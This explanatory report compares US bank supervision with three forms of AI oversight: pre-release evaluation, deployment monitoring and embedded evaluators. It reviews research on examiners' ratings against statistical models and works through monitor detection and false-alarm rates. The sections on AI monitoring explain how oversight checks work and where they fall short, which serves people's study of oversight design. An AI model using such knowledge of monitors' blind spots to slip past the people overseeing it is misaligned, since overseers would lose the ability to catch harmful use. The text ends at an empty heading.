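# Overseeing AI Systems by Monitoring in Use or Testing Before Release: Evidence from Bank Supervision

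## How banks and AI systems are overseen from inside and from outside

In bank supervision, government agencies monitor banks and step in when one takes too much risk or starts to lose money. Agencies in the United States assess a bank mainly by sending examiners to read its files and question its staff, and by running statistical models on the figures it reports every quarter. They have used both methods since the 1970s, and economists have measured what problems each method detects.

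Oversight of artificial intelligence is much younger than bank supervision, but overseers face a related choice. They can test an AI system before its developer releases it, monitor it once people are using it, or place outside assessors inside the company that built it. Staff and money used for one of these are not available for the others, so it matters which finds the most problems. The banking record is an obvious source of guidance, though people disagree about how far it applies to AI.

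### What banks report, and what the agencies do with it

Three federal agencies share most of the work of supervising banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) charters and supervises national banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits and examines state-chartered banks that are not members of the Federal Reserve System. The Federal Reserve supervises state-chartered banks that are members. Berry (2026) reports in *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision* that the Federal Reserve is regrouping its supervisors into five regions.

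Every US bank files a Call Report each quarter. This financial statement covers what the bank owns and owes, what it earned, and how many of its loans are behind on payments. Because all banks fill in the same form, a computer can compare thousands of them at once.

The OCC began doing this in 1975, according to *Off-Site Surveillance Systems*, a chapter in the FDIC's 1997 history of the banking crises of the 1980s and early 1990s. After a large national bank failed in 1973, the OCC hired the accounting firm Haskins & Sells to recommend changes to its examinations. The firm advised it to rely less on comprehensive reviews of a bank's assets, make banks report more, and build a computerised system for reading the reports. The OCC did so, and it also lengthened the usual gap between examinations from 12 months to 18.

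An off-site model is a statistical model that scores a bank's condition from the data it reports, without a visit. It differs from a simpler tool, the supervisory screen, in which supervisors pick out a few financial ratios that have given warning in the past and use their own experience to weigh them. Gilbert, Meyer and Vaughan (2002), in *Could a CAMELS Downgrade Model Improve Off-Site Surveillance?*, describe the two models that the Federal Reserve was then running under the name SEER, the System for Estimating Examination Ratings. One estimated the probability that a bank would fail, or that its tangible capital would drop below 2 percent of its assets, within the next two years. It had the form of a probit regression:

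P(failure) = Φ(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ)

Each x is a fact about the bank, such as its capital as a share of assets, its return on assets, its overdue loans or its holdings of securities that it could sell quickly. Each b is a weight, which statisticians estimate from the records of banks that failed and banks that survived. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. The other SEER model used the bank's latest figures and previous examination rating to estimate the rating that examiners would give if they visited now.

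A model of this kind can detect only problems that have already affected many banks. So few banks failed after the early 1990s that in 2002 the failure model still used weights based on data ending in 1991. Supervisors can add a screen for a new risk much faster, which is one reason they kept both the screens and the model.

Supervisors use the score to decide where to look more closely, not as a final judgment on the bank. They may examine the bank earlier than planned, ask it to explain a sudden change, or add a specialist in interest-rate risk to the examination team.

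### The examination and the rating

In an on-site examination, supervisors use a bank's internal files, systems and staff, usually on its premises. Title 12 of the U.S. Code, the federal banking law, lets examiners thoroughly examine the bank and its affiliates, and lets the agencies take testimony under oath. It also requires the responsible agency to conduct a full-scope, on-site examination of each insured bank at least once every 12 months, though the agency may accept a state agency's examination in alternate years. According to the OCC's handbook for examiners, *Bank Supervision Process*, a full-scope examination must be "sufficient in scope" to assess all of the bank's ratings and reach a conclusion about its risk profile.

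Some smaller banks can go 18 months between examinations. To qualify, a bank must be well capitalised, and its last examination must have found it well managed and in good condition or better. It must also have no formal enforcement orders against it and no recent change of control. Until September 2026 the size limit was $3 billion in assets. Congress has since doubled it to $6 billion, as the three agencies announced in the OCC's *Agencies Reduce Regulatory Burden for Community Banks* (2026). The regulators expect that up to 188 more banks may qualify, according to Sanneh's *Regulators allow more banks to opt for 18-month exam cycle* (2026).

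Examiners monitor banks off-site between visits. At community banks, which the OCC defines as those with up to $30 billion in assets, they review the main financial risk indicators each quarter and talk to the managers about growth, new risks and changes of personnel. The OCC's *Examinations* (2025), a bulletin to banks, gave this quarterly work more weight. Since January 2026, the agency has dropped the examination tasks required only by its own policy, though the law still requires visits. Examiners now fit each community bank examination to the bank's size, complexity and risks.

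An examination ends in a CAMELS rating. Examiners grade six things from 1 (best) to 5 (worst): capital adequacy, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity, and sensitivity to market risk. They use these grades to set a composite rating on the same scale. A bank with a composite of 1 or 2 counts as safe and sound. A 3 means the examiners have some concern about at least one component, a 4 means they see unsafe practices and serious deficiencies, and a 5 means they consider failure highly probable. Gilbert and colleagues report that nearly 94 percent of banks had a composite of 1 or 2 in March 2000. The rating is confidential, so depositors and investors do not see it. Older studies write "CAMEL" because the agencies added market risk only in the 1990s.

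The rating system dates from 1979, according to a 2026 statement by Hill, the FDIC's chairman. On December 4, 2026, the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC, 2026), through which the agencies agree on common standards, finished the system's first comprehensive revision in 30 years. The six components and the basic structure stay, but examiners are to concentrate on whatever could materially affect a bank's finances. The council's May proposal aimed to narrow the management grade and reduce its influence on the composite, according to the law firm Debevoise's *What the FFIEC's Proposed Revisions to CAMELS Exam Ratings Mean* (2026). The council can only recommend the revision, which each agency must still adopt. Newsroom America's *OCC Comptroller Gould Backs FFIEC Revisions to CAMELS Rating System* (2026) reports that OCC examiners will use the old version until their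 agency does so.

### Teams that stay

An annual visit suits a bank that a small team can examine in one trip. The largest banks are too big and too varied for that, so their supervision is continuous. The OCC's *Large and Global Financial Institutions* describes a continuous on-site presence at institutions with more than $500 billion in assets, and the OCC's handbook for large banks describes examiners who work there full time. These are called resident examiners. The agency assigns each of them to one large bank, often with a desk in the building.

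Examiners need to be assigned to a particular bank, but they don't need desks there. A dedicated team can read the bank's internal reports and meet its managers every week from an office across town. A team of international regulators recommended roughly this in a review that Comptroller Tom Curry had requested, urging the OCC to move its resident examiners out of the biggest banks. American Banker covered the review in *Examiners in residence should be pulled out of megabanks*.

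### Three ways to oversee an AI system

Pre-release evaluation is the testing of an AI model before its release by the developer, a government institute or a contractor. A tester might, for example, give a new model a set of hacking exercises on isolated computers and record how many it completes without help. If it completes the hard ones, the developer may hold the model back or add safeguards before releasing it. The tester works with the model directly and does not have to rely on anyone else's account of what it can do. But the result describes the model on the day of the test, with the tools and instructions it had then. It does not cover what the model can do if a user later connects it to other software or finds a better way of prompting it.

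Deployment monitoring means automated or human review of what an AI system does in real use. A company might run a second, smaller model over people's conversations with its chatbot. When that model flags a conversation in which someone seems to be building malicious software, an employee reads it and decides whether to close the account. Real use includes use inside the company, so a monitor can also review what AI agents do when the developer's own engineers use them to write code and run experiments, sometimes well before the public gets the same model.

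An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access close to an employee's. The evaluator might read the internal discussion of a worrying test result on the day it comes in and ask the engineers about it that afternoon. In 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had slightly less access when it reviewed a risk report by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models (METR, 2025). Anthropic shared existing internal documents, answered METR's questions in writing and made key employees available for interviews. METR could also use its own earlier tests of Claude models. Its internal access was for reviewing that one report, whereas an embedded evaluator keeps access after a report is finished and can find problems that no one thought to include. Outside assessors have since taken up embedded posts, on terms that differ between companies.

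### Where, when and who

Oversight can be "embedded", done by people inside the company, or "central", done by an office elsewhere that works from the data it receives. Comparing AI with banking in these terms mixes up three questions, and an answer to one does not settle the others.

One difference between overseers is whether they have internal access or must rely on what the company submits. Internal access lets them choose what to look at. An off-site model uses only the lines on the Call Report, whereas an examiner who is concerned about a loan can ask for its file. The FDIC points out that the accuracy of the submitted figures depends partly on examiners' visits, because banks recognise losses more promptly when examiners come to check.

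Overseers also differ in when they gather information, whether before release or during use. Bank supervision happens almost entirely during use. Its nearest counterpart to a pre-release test is probably the one-time examination, provided for in the U.S. Code, of an institution that has applied for deposit insurance. In regular examinations, examiners review a bank that is already lending, and they return within 12 or 18 months. By contrast, a developer may test a model thoroughly in the weeks before release and never repeat the tests in the same depth.

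Who gathers the information is a separate matter, and it can be the company, a contractor or the state. In banking, the bank fills in the form, and public employees run the model and carry out the examination. The OCC now encourages its examiners to use a community bank's own audit and risk reports where they judge these reliable, but the state still has the legal power to examine the bank directly. An AI company, by contrast, can write the test, run it, monitor the released system and report on all of it without any outsider taking part.

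| Form of oversight | Where the information comes from | When | Who gathers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-site model | Data the bank submits | Every quarter, during use | The bank reports; the state scores |
| On-site examination | Internal files, systems and staff | Every 12 or 18 months, during use | The state |
| Resident examiner | Internal files, systems and staff | Continuously, during use | The state |
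| Pre-release evaluation | Direct tests of the model | Before release | Company, contractor or state |
| Deployment monitoring | Internal records of use; outsiders often get only a summary | Continuously, during use | Mostly the company |
| Embedded evaluator | Internal documents, systems and staff | Before release and during use | An outside assessor |

No AI row matches a banking row in every column. Pre-release evaluation is direct, like a bank examination, but it happens at a different time and a different party often conducts it. It also examines the product, while a bank examiner spends much of the visit on the people who run the institution. Deployment monitoring is as regular as an off-site model and uses far richer data than a quarterly form, but the company usually holds that data and decides how much to share. The embedded evaluator comes closest to a banking counterpart, the resident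 examiner, but the resident examiner's role is backed by law.

### Detection rates and false alarm rates

Comparing methods requires both their detection rates and their false alarm rates. The detection rate is the share of real problems that a method flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound cases that it flags.

Suppose a model scores 1,000 banks, and 40 of them will be in serious trouble within two years. The model flags 100 banks, including 30 of the 40, so its detection rate is 75 percent. The other 70 flagged banks are among the 960 sound ones, so its false alarm rate is about 7 percent. Neither rate means much alone, because a model that flagged every bank would have a detection rate of 100 percent and be useless. Most methods rank banks from riskiest to safest, and someone has to choose how many to flag. If supervisors flag more banks, they will usually catch more bad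 ones but also waste more visits on good ones.

Even a low false alarm rate can create a lot of wasted work when real problems are rare. In the bank example, 70 of the 100 flags were wrong, although the false alarm rate was only 7 percent. An AI monitor might read a million conversations, 100 of them harmful, with a detection rate of 90 percent and a false alarm rate of 1 percent. It would flag 90 harmful conversations and 9,999 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct, and a person might have to read every flagged conversation to find the harmful ones.

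Both rates depend on someone eventually knowing which cases were bad. This is easy with bank failures, which are public and have a date. A downgrade in a CAMELS rating is weaker evidence because examiners themselves decide on it. Bad cases are even harder to identify in AI monitoring. If the monitor misses a harmful conversation and nobody complains, the conversation is recorded as harmless, and the monitor's detection rate looks better than it is.

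## Forecasting tests: examiners' ratings against statistical models

Economists compare examiners' ratings with statistical models by taking the ratings that banks held on a past date and the scores an off-site model would have given the same banks, then counting how many of the later failures each would have flagged. In the late 1980s, ratings from examinations no more than two quarters old predicted failures about as well as a simple model did, but the model did better than older ratings. In data from 2000 to 2023, ratings predicted failures slightly better than financial ratios in the year before a failure, but much worse four to five years before.

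### A test on 9,880 banks

In *A CAMEL Rating's Shelf Life* (1995), the Federal Reserve economists Cole and Gunther made this comparison for the late 1980s, when many banks were failing and many had gone several years without an examination. A journal published their work in 1998 as *Predicting Bank Failures*.

Their off-site model was a probit regression like the SEER failure model, with seven ratios, each a share of the bank's gross assets. They expected three of these to lower the chance of failure: equity capital, net income, and investment securities, which a bank can sell if depositors want their money back. They expected the other four to raise it:

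- loans at least 90 days overdue on which the bank still counts the interest as income
- loans on which it has stopped counting the interest
- property it holds, mostly through foreclosure
- certificates of deposit of $100,000 or more, an expensive kind of funding that can leave quickly

All seven worked in the expected direction. Together they cover four of the five CAMEL components. The model had no measure of management.

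Cole and Gunther wanted to imitate what a supervisor could have done at the time, so they estimated the weights from earlier data, using ratios from the end of 1985 and failures between April 1986 and March 1988. They applied those weights to ratios from the end of 1987 to predict failures between April 1988 and March 1990. They skipped the first quarter after each set of ratios because supervisors had to wait 45 to 70 days for usable Call Report data. They could get ratings for 9,880 of the 13,365 banks that otherwise qualified, and 244 of those 9,880 failed during the two-year forecast period.

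Ratings have only five values, too few to pick out the worst tenth of banks. So the economists ranked the banks by composite rating and then, within each rating, by the average of the five component grades. Examiners never meant the grades to be used this way, but other weightings gave much the same results. The economists then flagged the worst 10 percent on each list. The table shows the detection rates by the age of the rating.

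| Date of the financial data behind the rating | Banks | Detection rate, ratings | Detection rate, model |
|---|---|---|---|
| October to December 1987 | 2,254 | 89% | 87% |
| July to December 1987 | 4,529 | 88% | 87% |
| April to December 1987 | 6,358 | 78% | 85% |
| January to December 1987 | 7,872 | 73% | 86% |
| 1986 or earlier | 2,008 | 59% | 95% |
| All dates | 9,880 | 74% | 88% |

Each of the first four rows includes the banks in the row above it. The ratings did about as well as the model until the sample included banks whose last examination used data from the spring of 1987. Cole and Gunther concluded that once a rating is more than two quarters old, the model usually predicts a bank's survival better than the rating does.

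Flagging the worst tenth of the full sample meant flagging 988 banks. The model's list contained about 215 of the 244 failures and about 773 banks that survived. The list based on ratings contained about 181 failures and about 807 survivors. The false alarm rates were therefore almost the same, at 8.0 and 8.4 percent of the 9,636 surviving banks, but the model missed about 29 failures and the ratings missed about 63. On either list, about one bank in five went on to fail.

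Some of those false alarms probably resulted from good supervision. Examiners give a bank a 5 partly so that someone will act on it, and if the bank then raises capital and survives, the rating counts as a false alarm. A model that flagged the same bank is also charged with a false alarm, but the rating is more likely to have prompted the bank to raise capital. Cole and Gunther noted that examiners designed ratings to summarise a bank's condition and never intended them to forecast failure.

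### Which banks had old ratings

The 59 percent figure for the oldest ratings probably exaggerates how fast a rating goes out of date. Cole and Gunther note that supervisors generally examine banks rated 4 or 5 twice a year. If supervisors did something similar in 1987, a bank that had gone more than a year without an examination had usually looked sound at its last one. Most of the banks that failed in that group would then have had good ratings, so a ranking by rating was bound to miss many of them. Measuring the effect of age alone would require banks whose examination dates were unrelated to their condition.

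This matters less for a supervisor deciding where to send examiners. At the end of 1987 a supervisor had the ratings on file, regardless of how old they were or why, so 74 percent against 88 percent is the right comparison for that decision.

Cole and Gunther got similar results for other two-year periods between 1988 and 1992, but too few banks failed after that for them to repeat the test. They estimated that a model like theirs needs 50 to 100 failures to forecast accurately, and only 11 banks failed in 1994. They left open whether weights from the 1980s would work in later decades.

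### Why a fresh examination also improves the model

When examinations were recent, the ratings' detection rate was only two percentage points higher than that of a model with seven ratios, even though examiners have the Call Report too and also see the loan files and talk to the managers.

Cole and Gunther found this surprising. Their explanation was that when examiners find bad loans that a bank has not written off, they make the bank write them off or set aside reserves. The bank's Call Report then shows less capital, lower income and lower asset quality. The model uses these measures as inputs, so its forecasts partly reflect what the examiners found. Research on how banks correct their Call Reports after examinations supports this explanation.

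The test compares examiners' ratings with a model that uses accounts examiners have helped to correct, so it does not show how a model would perform if nobody visited banks. If the agencies stopped their visits, the accounts would probably get worse and so would the forecasts, though we cannot estimate by how much from the 1987 figures.

One result in the table fits poorly with this explanation. The model had its highest detection rate, 95 percent, among banks that examiners had not visited for a year or more. If it depended heavily on recent corrections, it should have done worst there. Perhaps many of those banks were already in such bad shape that even uncorrected accounts showed it. The feedback from examinations is surely real, but the model's accuracy probably did not depend on a visit in the previous few months.

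### Two quarters or twelve

Hirtle and Lopez (1999), in *Supervisory Information and the Frequency of Bank Examinations*, found that information from an examination stays useful for 6 to 12 quarters. This is compatible with Cole and Gunther's figure of two quarters, because Hirtle and Lopez measured how long an old examination continues to add information to the public accounts, whereas Cole and Gunther compared how well an old rating and a fresh set of accounts each forecast alone.

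An 18-month-old examiners' rating can easily predict bank failures less accurately than a statistical model and still add information the model lacks. Overdue loans and capital can change a great deal in a year, and the latest Call Report records those changes. The examiners' opinion of a bank's managers may stay accurate for longer, and the Call Report doesn't include it. Hirtle and Lopez also found that the information in ratings goes out of date faster at troubled banks, which are the banks that matter most in comparing failure predictions.

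Most banks now have an examination every four to six quarters. Hirtle and Lopez's results imply that the last examination is usually still informative when the next one begins, but by Cole and Gunther's estimate, the model forecasts better than the old rating alone for half to two-thirds of the time between examinations. These findings are compatible, and together they suggest using the old rating as one of the model's inputs. The second SEER model does this when it estimates the rating a bank would get today.

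In *Why Do Banks Disappear?* (2000), Wheelock and Wilson followed US banks from 1984 to 1993 and found that examiners' ratings predicted failure. They also studied acquisitions, because a weak bank may find a buyer before it fails. A test that counts only failures would classify such a bank as a survivor and any warning about it as a false alarm.

Berger, Davies and Flannery, in *Comparing Market and Supervisory Assessments of Bank Performance*, compared supervisors with investors rather than with a statistical model. They asked whether supervisors' assessments or stock and bond market indicators better predicted changes in the performance of large bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks. The market indicators were generally more accurate, but supervisors may have had the advantage when their inspection was recent. This pattern is close to the one Cole and Gunther found.

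### Ratings before the failures of 2000 to 2023

Much better data are now available. *Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) uses confidential records of more than 200,000 examinations of around 10,000 banks between 2000 and 2023. About 550 of those banks failed.

In the final year before a bank failed, examiners usually knew it was in trouble. In that year, 70 percent of the failing banks' ratings were a 5 and 17 percent were a 4. Only 7 percent were a 1 or 2, which meant that examiners considered the bank safe and sound. Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, was one of these exceptions. Over the last five years before failure, however, 52 percent of the ratings were a 1 or 2.

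Correia and colleagues then measured how well the ratings separate banks that will fail from banks that won't. One way to do this without settling how many banks to flag is to try every possible threshold and plot the detection rate against the false alarm rate. The area under the resulting curve, usually shortened to AUC, summarises the whole plot in one number:

AUC = P(failing bank scores worse than surviving bank) + ½ × P(the two score the same)

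The AUC measures how often the ratings rank a randomly chosen bank that fails within the period as riskier than a randomly chosen bank that does not. Random guessing would give an AUC of 50 percent, and a perfect ranking would give 100 percent. For failure within one year, the ratings had an AUC of 96 percent.

A supervisor who uses ratings to predict failures still has to choose one threshold for flagging banks. According to Correia and colleagues, ratings can identify about 75 percent of failures with a false alarm rate under 1 percent, or close to 90 percent with a rate around 5 percent. About 0.29 percent of banks in their data failed within a year, which would be 29 failures among 10,000 banks. At the stricter threshold, supervisors would flag about 22 of the 29, along with up to 100 sound banks. At the looser one, they would flag about 26, along with about 500 sound banks, so they would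 catch four more failures but raise roughly 400 more false alarms.

The ratings probably succeed partly because examiners visit weak banks often. Correia and colleagues found an average gap of 415 days between examinations for all banks, but only 177 days for banks in their final year. That is just under two quarters, the age at which Cole and Gunther's ratings still matched the model. In Cole and Gunther's 1987 sample, by contrast, a fifth of the banks had ratings at least a year old. The good results after 2000 are therefore consistent with the earlier finding that ratings go out of date, because supervisors now seem to update them more often at weak banks.

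### One year ahead and five years ahead

In conference slides also titled *Supervising Failing Banks*, the same economists (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2026) compared ratings directly with financial ratios, using several forecasts over two horizons. They measured solvency by income and equity as shares of assets, and funding by the bank's reliance on expensive sources of money, such as time deposits and wholesale borrowing. They also used loan growth, and every forecast took account of the bank's age. The table gives the AUC on data they had not used to fit the forecasts.

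| Information in the forecast | Failure within one year | Failure four to five years later |
|---|---|---|
| Examiners' ratings | 96.0% | 65.6% |
| Solvency and funding | 93.3% | 72.3% |
| Loan growth | 72.2% | 73.8% |
| Solvency, funding and loan growth | 93.6% | 77.8% |
| All of these and the ratings | 95.7% | 79.0% |

One year ahead, examiners' ratings are slightly more accurate than the other forecasts in the table. Four to five years ahead, they are the least accurate, and adding them to the financial measures raises the AUC by only 1.2 points. Correia and colleagues call the ratings "reactive, rather than proactive".

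Loan growth is a mediocre predictor of failures in the coming year and, unlike everything else in the table, a slightly better predictor of failures much later. This is probably because a bank that lends too freely looks healthy at first, while its new loans earn interest and have not had time to go bad. The examiners' ratings also appear to miss this risk early on, although the Call Report showed the rapid growth.

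These results provide little evidence about the largest banks. Most of the banks in the sample were small, and most of the failures came from unpaid loans. Correia and colleagues warn that supervision may work differently at large, complex banks, and that interest-rate risk caused few of the failures they studied.

Off-site measures have also improved since Cole and Gunther's seven ratios. *Economic Capital* (2025), a post on the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's research blog, Liberty Street Economics, reports that a new measure of solvency identifies failing banks earlier and more accurately than conventional measures do. A comparison of examiners' ratings with one set of ratios therefore shows the least that an off-site model can achieve.

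### Whether one year is a low bar

Rimmy Tomy of the University of Chicago's business school, who discussed the paper at a conference, argued that predicting failure a year ahead is "a low bar" for judging ratings (Tomy 2026). Researchers showed in 1966 that simple accounting ratios can predict corporate bankruptcy over short horizons. The Altman Z-score, a well-known formula based on such ratios, is about 95 percent accurate one year ahead. A rating that takes weeks of examiners' time should do more than predict failure over the same period.

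Correia and colleagues took the high ratings in the final year before failure as a sign that supervisors are well informed. But Tomy suggested that a supervisor might give a bank a 5 only once outsiders could also see that it was going to fail, perhaps to protect the supervisor's own reputation. In the economists' chart of the years before failure, some financial ratios seem to move before the rating does. Tomy considers it an open question whether examinations reveal anything that is not already in public figures.

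The comparison with financial ratios partly answers this. One year ahead, the solvency and funding measures put about 7 in every 100 pairs of banks in the wrong order, and the ratings about 4. If examiners were only copying what the ratios showed, their ratings should not have done better. But they might have relied on other public signals, since outsiders can see more than these few measures.

I think Tomy is right about the horizon, though.

 

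Examiners' ratings contribute least to forecasts made four or five years before a bank fails, when a supervisor could still prevent many of its bad loans. A year before failure, the bank has usually made those loans, but a warning then still lets an agency close it sooner and save the deposit insurer some money.

### Who decides that a bank has failed

Failure is also a problematic test because a bank usually fails when a supervisory agency decides to close it. If examiners give a bank a 5 in March because its capital is nearly gone, and the agency closes it in September for the same reason, the rating has correctly predicted the failure, but both come from the same judgment. Some of the 96 percent must therefore reflect supervisors' ability to predict their own decisions.

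Correia and colleagues give this point much more weight in the latest version of their paper. In the October 2025 abstract, they emphasised how accurately supervisors anticipate failures. In the July 2026 abstract, they instead emphasise that closures typically follow from "hard information about book equity", meaning the capital shown in a bank's accounts. They add that supervisors partly produce this information by making troubled banks recognise losses. The *Journal of Finance* has accepted the paper, according to Stephan Luck's page on the New York Fed's website.

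This circularity also helps the off-site model, because one of its main inputs is equity, which agencies also look at when they decide whether to close a bank. Stricter examiners can both lower a bank's reported equity and make its closure more likely. Neither method gets a fully independent test, though the ratings probably benefit more, since the agencies that assign them also take part in the closure decisions.

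Failures from before the FDIC was created in the 1930s partly avoid this problem. Owners or panicking depositors usually closed a bank then, so a forecast could not succeed merely by anticipating a supervisor's decision. In *Failing Banks*, Correia, Luck and Verner (2026) assembled records of most US commercial banks from 1863 to 2024. Across this period, failing banks had rising losses, weakening solvency and a growing dependence on expensive funding, and their failures were highly predictable from simple measures in published accounts. The evidence for off-site models is therefore not limited to closures that supervisors chose. CAMELS ratings have no comparable record because the rating system began in 1979.

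## Examination records: what examiners find that reported data omit

Confidential examination records give more direct evidence of what examiners learn inside a bank than forecasting tests, which compare examiners' ratings with a model's scores. The records show most clearly that examiners find loan losses. Troubled banks tend to understate their losses, and many correct their accounts soon after an examiner's visit. Examiners may also learn useful things that never reach the accounts, but the evidence for this is weaker because economists have to infer it from ratings that a model fails to predict.

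### Ratings that a model does not predict

*Bank Supervision as Information Production* (Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) uses records of 25,245 examinations of 2,593 bank holding companies between 2005 and 2023. A holding company gets its own rating, separate from its banks' CAMELS ratings but on the same scale. Only the Federal Reserve assigns this rating, so differences between agencies cannot distort the results.

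Their method has two steps. They first fit a regression that predicts each rating R:

R = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₆x₆ + error

The six x's are the company's previous rating, its size, its return on assets, and its equity, securities and loans as shares of assets. For larger and publicly traded companies, the economists added more accounting ratios and stock market data. They then rounded the prediction to a whole number and subtracted it from the actual rating:

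departure = R − round(predicted R)

For a company with a previous rating of 2 and the median value on every other measure, the regression predicts a rating of about 2.05, which rounds to 2. If the examiner gives it a 3, the departure is +1, meaning the rating is one grade tougher than predicted.

In the second step, the economists tested whether departures are larger when examiners have better access to private information. They ignored the sign of the departure, because an examiner may learn something good or something bad:

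|departure| = c × (measure of access) + controls + error

The average departure from the predicted rating was 0.219 of a grade. Since departures are whole numbers, at most about 22 percent of ratings differed from the prediction. The table shows how that average changed with three measures of access. In a remote examination, examiners don't visit the bank but still assign a rating, so it is different from an off-site model.

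| Comparison | Change in average departure | Relative to the 0.219 average |
|---|---|---|
| Examiner's office over 50 miles away, rather than within 25 | −0.033 | 15% smaller |
| Remote examination, rather than on-site | −0.027 | 12% smaller |
| Publicly traded company, rather than privately held | −0.042 | about 20% smaller |

All three results fit the idea that examiners learn more when they are close to a company, and that closeness matters most when outsiders know little about the company. Departures were clearly smaller in remote examinations than in on-site ones at privately held companies, but almost the same at publicly traded companies.

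These effects are small. A difference of 0.027 means that if 100 examinations were on-site instead of remote, about three more ratings would differ from the prediction by one grade. The result for remote examinations is also less certain than the result for distance. It remained when Beyhaghi and colleagues compared each company with itself over time, but fell to 0.003, effectively zero, when they kept only examinations in which the company had changed examiners. Distance still had an effect in that smaller sample. They suggest that too few of these companies switched between remote and on-site examinations to show an effect.

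The effect of remote work was largest from 2020 to 2023, when the pandemic kept examiners out of banks for long periods, and was not statistically significant from 2009 to 2019.

### How much of a rating a computer could reproduce

Beyhaghi and colleagues say that observable information explains 70 to 80 percent of the variation in ratings. The main models they report explain 68 to 73 percent. The "observable" information includes the company's last confidential rating, so neither figure shows that a computer could do most of an examiner's work from the accounts alone.

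If the median company in the example had a previous rating of 1 or 3 instead of 2, with the same accounts, the model would predict that rating instead. For an ordinary company, then, the model's prediction is largely the last examiner's rating. The 70 to 80 percent therefore measures how steady ratings are from one examination to the next, given the accounts, not how well anyone could predict ratings if examiners stopped visiting.

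The unexplained part therefore also understates what examiners have learned over the years. If an examiner found in 2012 that a company's managers were careless and gave the company a 3, the 2013 prediction already reflected that finding.

### Information, temperament or noise

A departure shows that the examiner disagreed with the model, but the examiner could be wrong. Tomy, who also discussed this paper, objected that the economists treat everything their regression leaves unexplained as the examiner's contribution. Tomy wrote the rating as:

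R = a + bX + cZ + u

Here X is the public information, Z is what the examiner has access to, and u is everything else. Because the regression leaves out Z, its unexplained part contains the examiner's private information and judgment. It also contains the effect of any public fact missing from the model, random noise, and measurement error.

Tomy also warned that if the examiner's private information (Z) is related to the public figures (X), the first step attributes some of that information to the public figures, which can bias the second step. For example, publicly traded companies tend to be large, so the effects of size and of public trading are hard to separate. The economists also ignore the noise in the departures when they use them to predict what happens to a bank, which makes the results look more certain than they are. Tomy recommended putting public and private information into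 a single regression.

The May 2026 version of the paper includes such checks. With them, the effect of a remote examination barely changes, from 0.026 to 0.024. The effect of distance, measured here by comparing offices above and below the median distance, falls from 0.022 to 0.015. These checks address much of the concern about bias, but they cannot show how much of the unexplained part is information, temperament or noise.

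Examiners' strictness certainly accounts for some of the difference between actual and predicted ratings. Beyhaghi and colleagues measured each examiner's strictness by averaging how far that examiner's ratings departed from predictions at all other companies. An examiner who was one grade tougher than predicted elsewhere was about a quarter of a grade tougher at the company being rated. Strictness also changed from year to year. During the 2007–2009 financial crisis, ratings were on average as much as 0.28 of a grade milder than predicted, and in 2014 they were 0.08 of a grade tougher.

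The economists found that a year after a rating one grade tougher than predicted, the company's assets were 5.9 percent lower than otherwise expected, its loans were 2.1 percentage points lower as a share of assets, and its equity was 0.3 points higher. The gap in assets was nearly the same, 5.6 percent, when they compared ratings by the same examiner, so consistently strict examiners do not explain it.

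Companies respond to tough ratings, but this doesn't prove that the ratings were right, because a bad rating can restrict a company's dividends and acquisitions even if the company doesn't deserve it.

Later loan losses are a better test of accuracy, and they do not show that the examiners were more accurate than the model. When examiners were one grade milder than the model predicted, bad loans a year later were 0.1 percentage points of assets higher, compared with an average of 1.3 percent. If the examiners had been mild because they had seen something reassuring in the files, the loans should not have turned out worse. Beyhaghi and colleagues think that lenient ratings let risk build up, but the model may just have been more accurate in these cases. Tougher ratings had no measurable relation to later bad loans, possibly because the companies had cut back their lending.

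Examiners' judgments depart more from the reported data when the bank is nearby, the examination is in person or the company is private. Random noise would not produce this pattern, so examiners probably learn something from being there. Some of what they learn may be misleading, because managers may find it easier to persuade an examiner they meet face to face.

### Losses that banks report only after a visit

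Corrected accounts avoid much of this difficulty, because they show a specific number before and after examiners arrive.

A bank keeps a reserve for the losses it expects on its loans. When it adds to the reserve, it records an expense called a provision, which lowers its income and eventually its capital. The bank's own managers estimate these losses, and a weak bank has a reason to estimate low because supervisors restrict banks that are short of capital. If examiners find the reserve too small, they normally make the bank add to it, and they may also make it correct a Call Report it has already filed.

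Gunther and Moore (2002), in *Loss Underreporting and the Auditing Role of Bank Exams*, compared 25,514 year-end Call Reports from 1996 to 1998 as first published with the same reports as they stood in May 2000. Among banks that had an examination in the first quarter after the report date, 6.3 percent had revised their capital down. The later the examination, the lower this share was, and it was 2.8 percent for banks with none that year. Upward revisions to capital showed no such pattern.

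The difference is much larger where examiners found new problems. An earlier article, *Financial Statements and Reality* (Gunther and Moore 2000), covers only banks rated 1 or 2 at their previous examination. When examiners downgraded one of these banks to a 3 or worse in the first quarter, it had a 36 percent chance of raising its provisions for the previous year. For banks that kept a good rating after a first-quarter examination, the chance was 1.4 percent. So when examiners find a new problem, the bank's published accounts have often understated it. The 36 percent does not measure the effect of the examination itself, because the downgrade and the correction often come from the same finding.

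Among the well-rated banks that raised their provisions, the median provision more than doubled after correction, from 0.25 to 0.52 percent of assets, and the average return on assets fell from 1.02 to 0.71 percent.

Examiners visit weak banks more often, and weak banks may correct their accounts more often even without an examination. To separate the effect of examinations from that of weakness, Gunther and Moore used the 12- or 18-month limit on the gap between examinations. The time left before that limit strongly affects when examiners arrive, but there is no obvious other reason for it to affect whether a bank corrects an old report. Using only this variation in timing, they estimated that an examination in the first half of the year raised the chance of an upward revision to provisions by 1.4 to 2.1 percentage points, depending on the year. This effect is large, since only 1.3 percent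 of all the reports had such a revision.

The effect also appeared among banks with a previous rating of 1 or 2. This is a problem for off-site monitoring because supervisors visit these banks least often and rely most on their reported figures. The years studied were calm for banks, and Gunther and Moore expected more banks to understate losses in a downturn, when troubled banks would leave examiners less time for routine visits.

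These counts miss some of what examiners find. A bank may record a newly discovered loss in its next Call Report instead of correcting an old one, so no revision appears. The counts also depend on examiners being right about the losses, which Gunther and Moore assumed.

### Revisions on the way to failure

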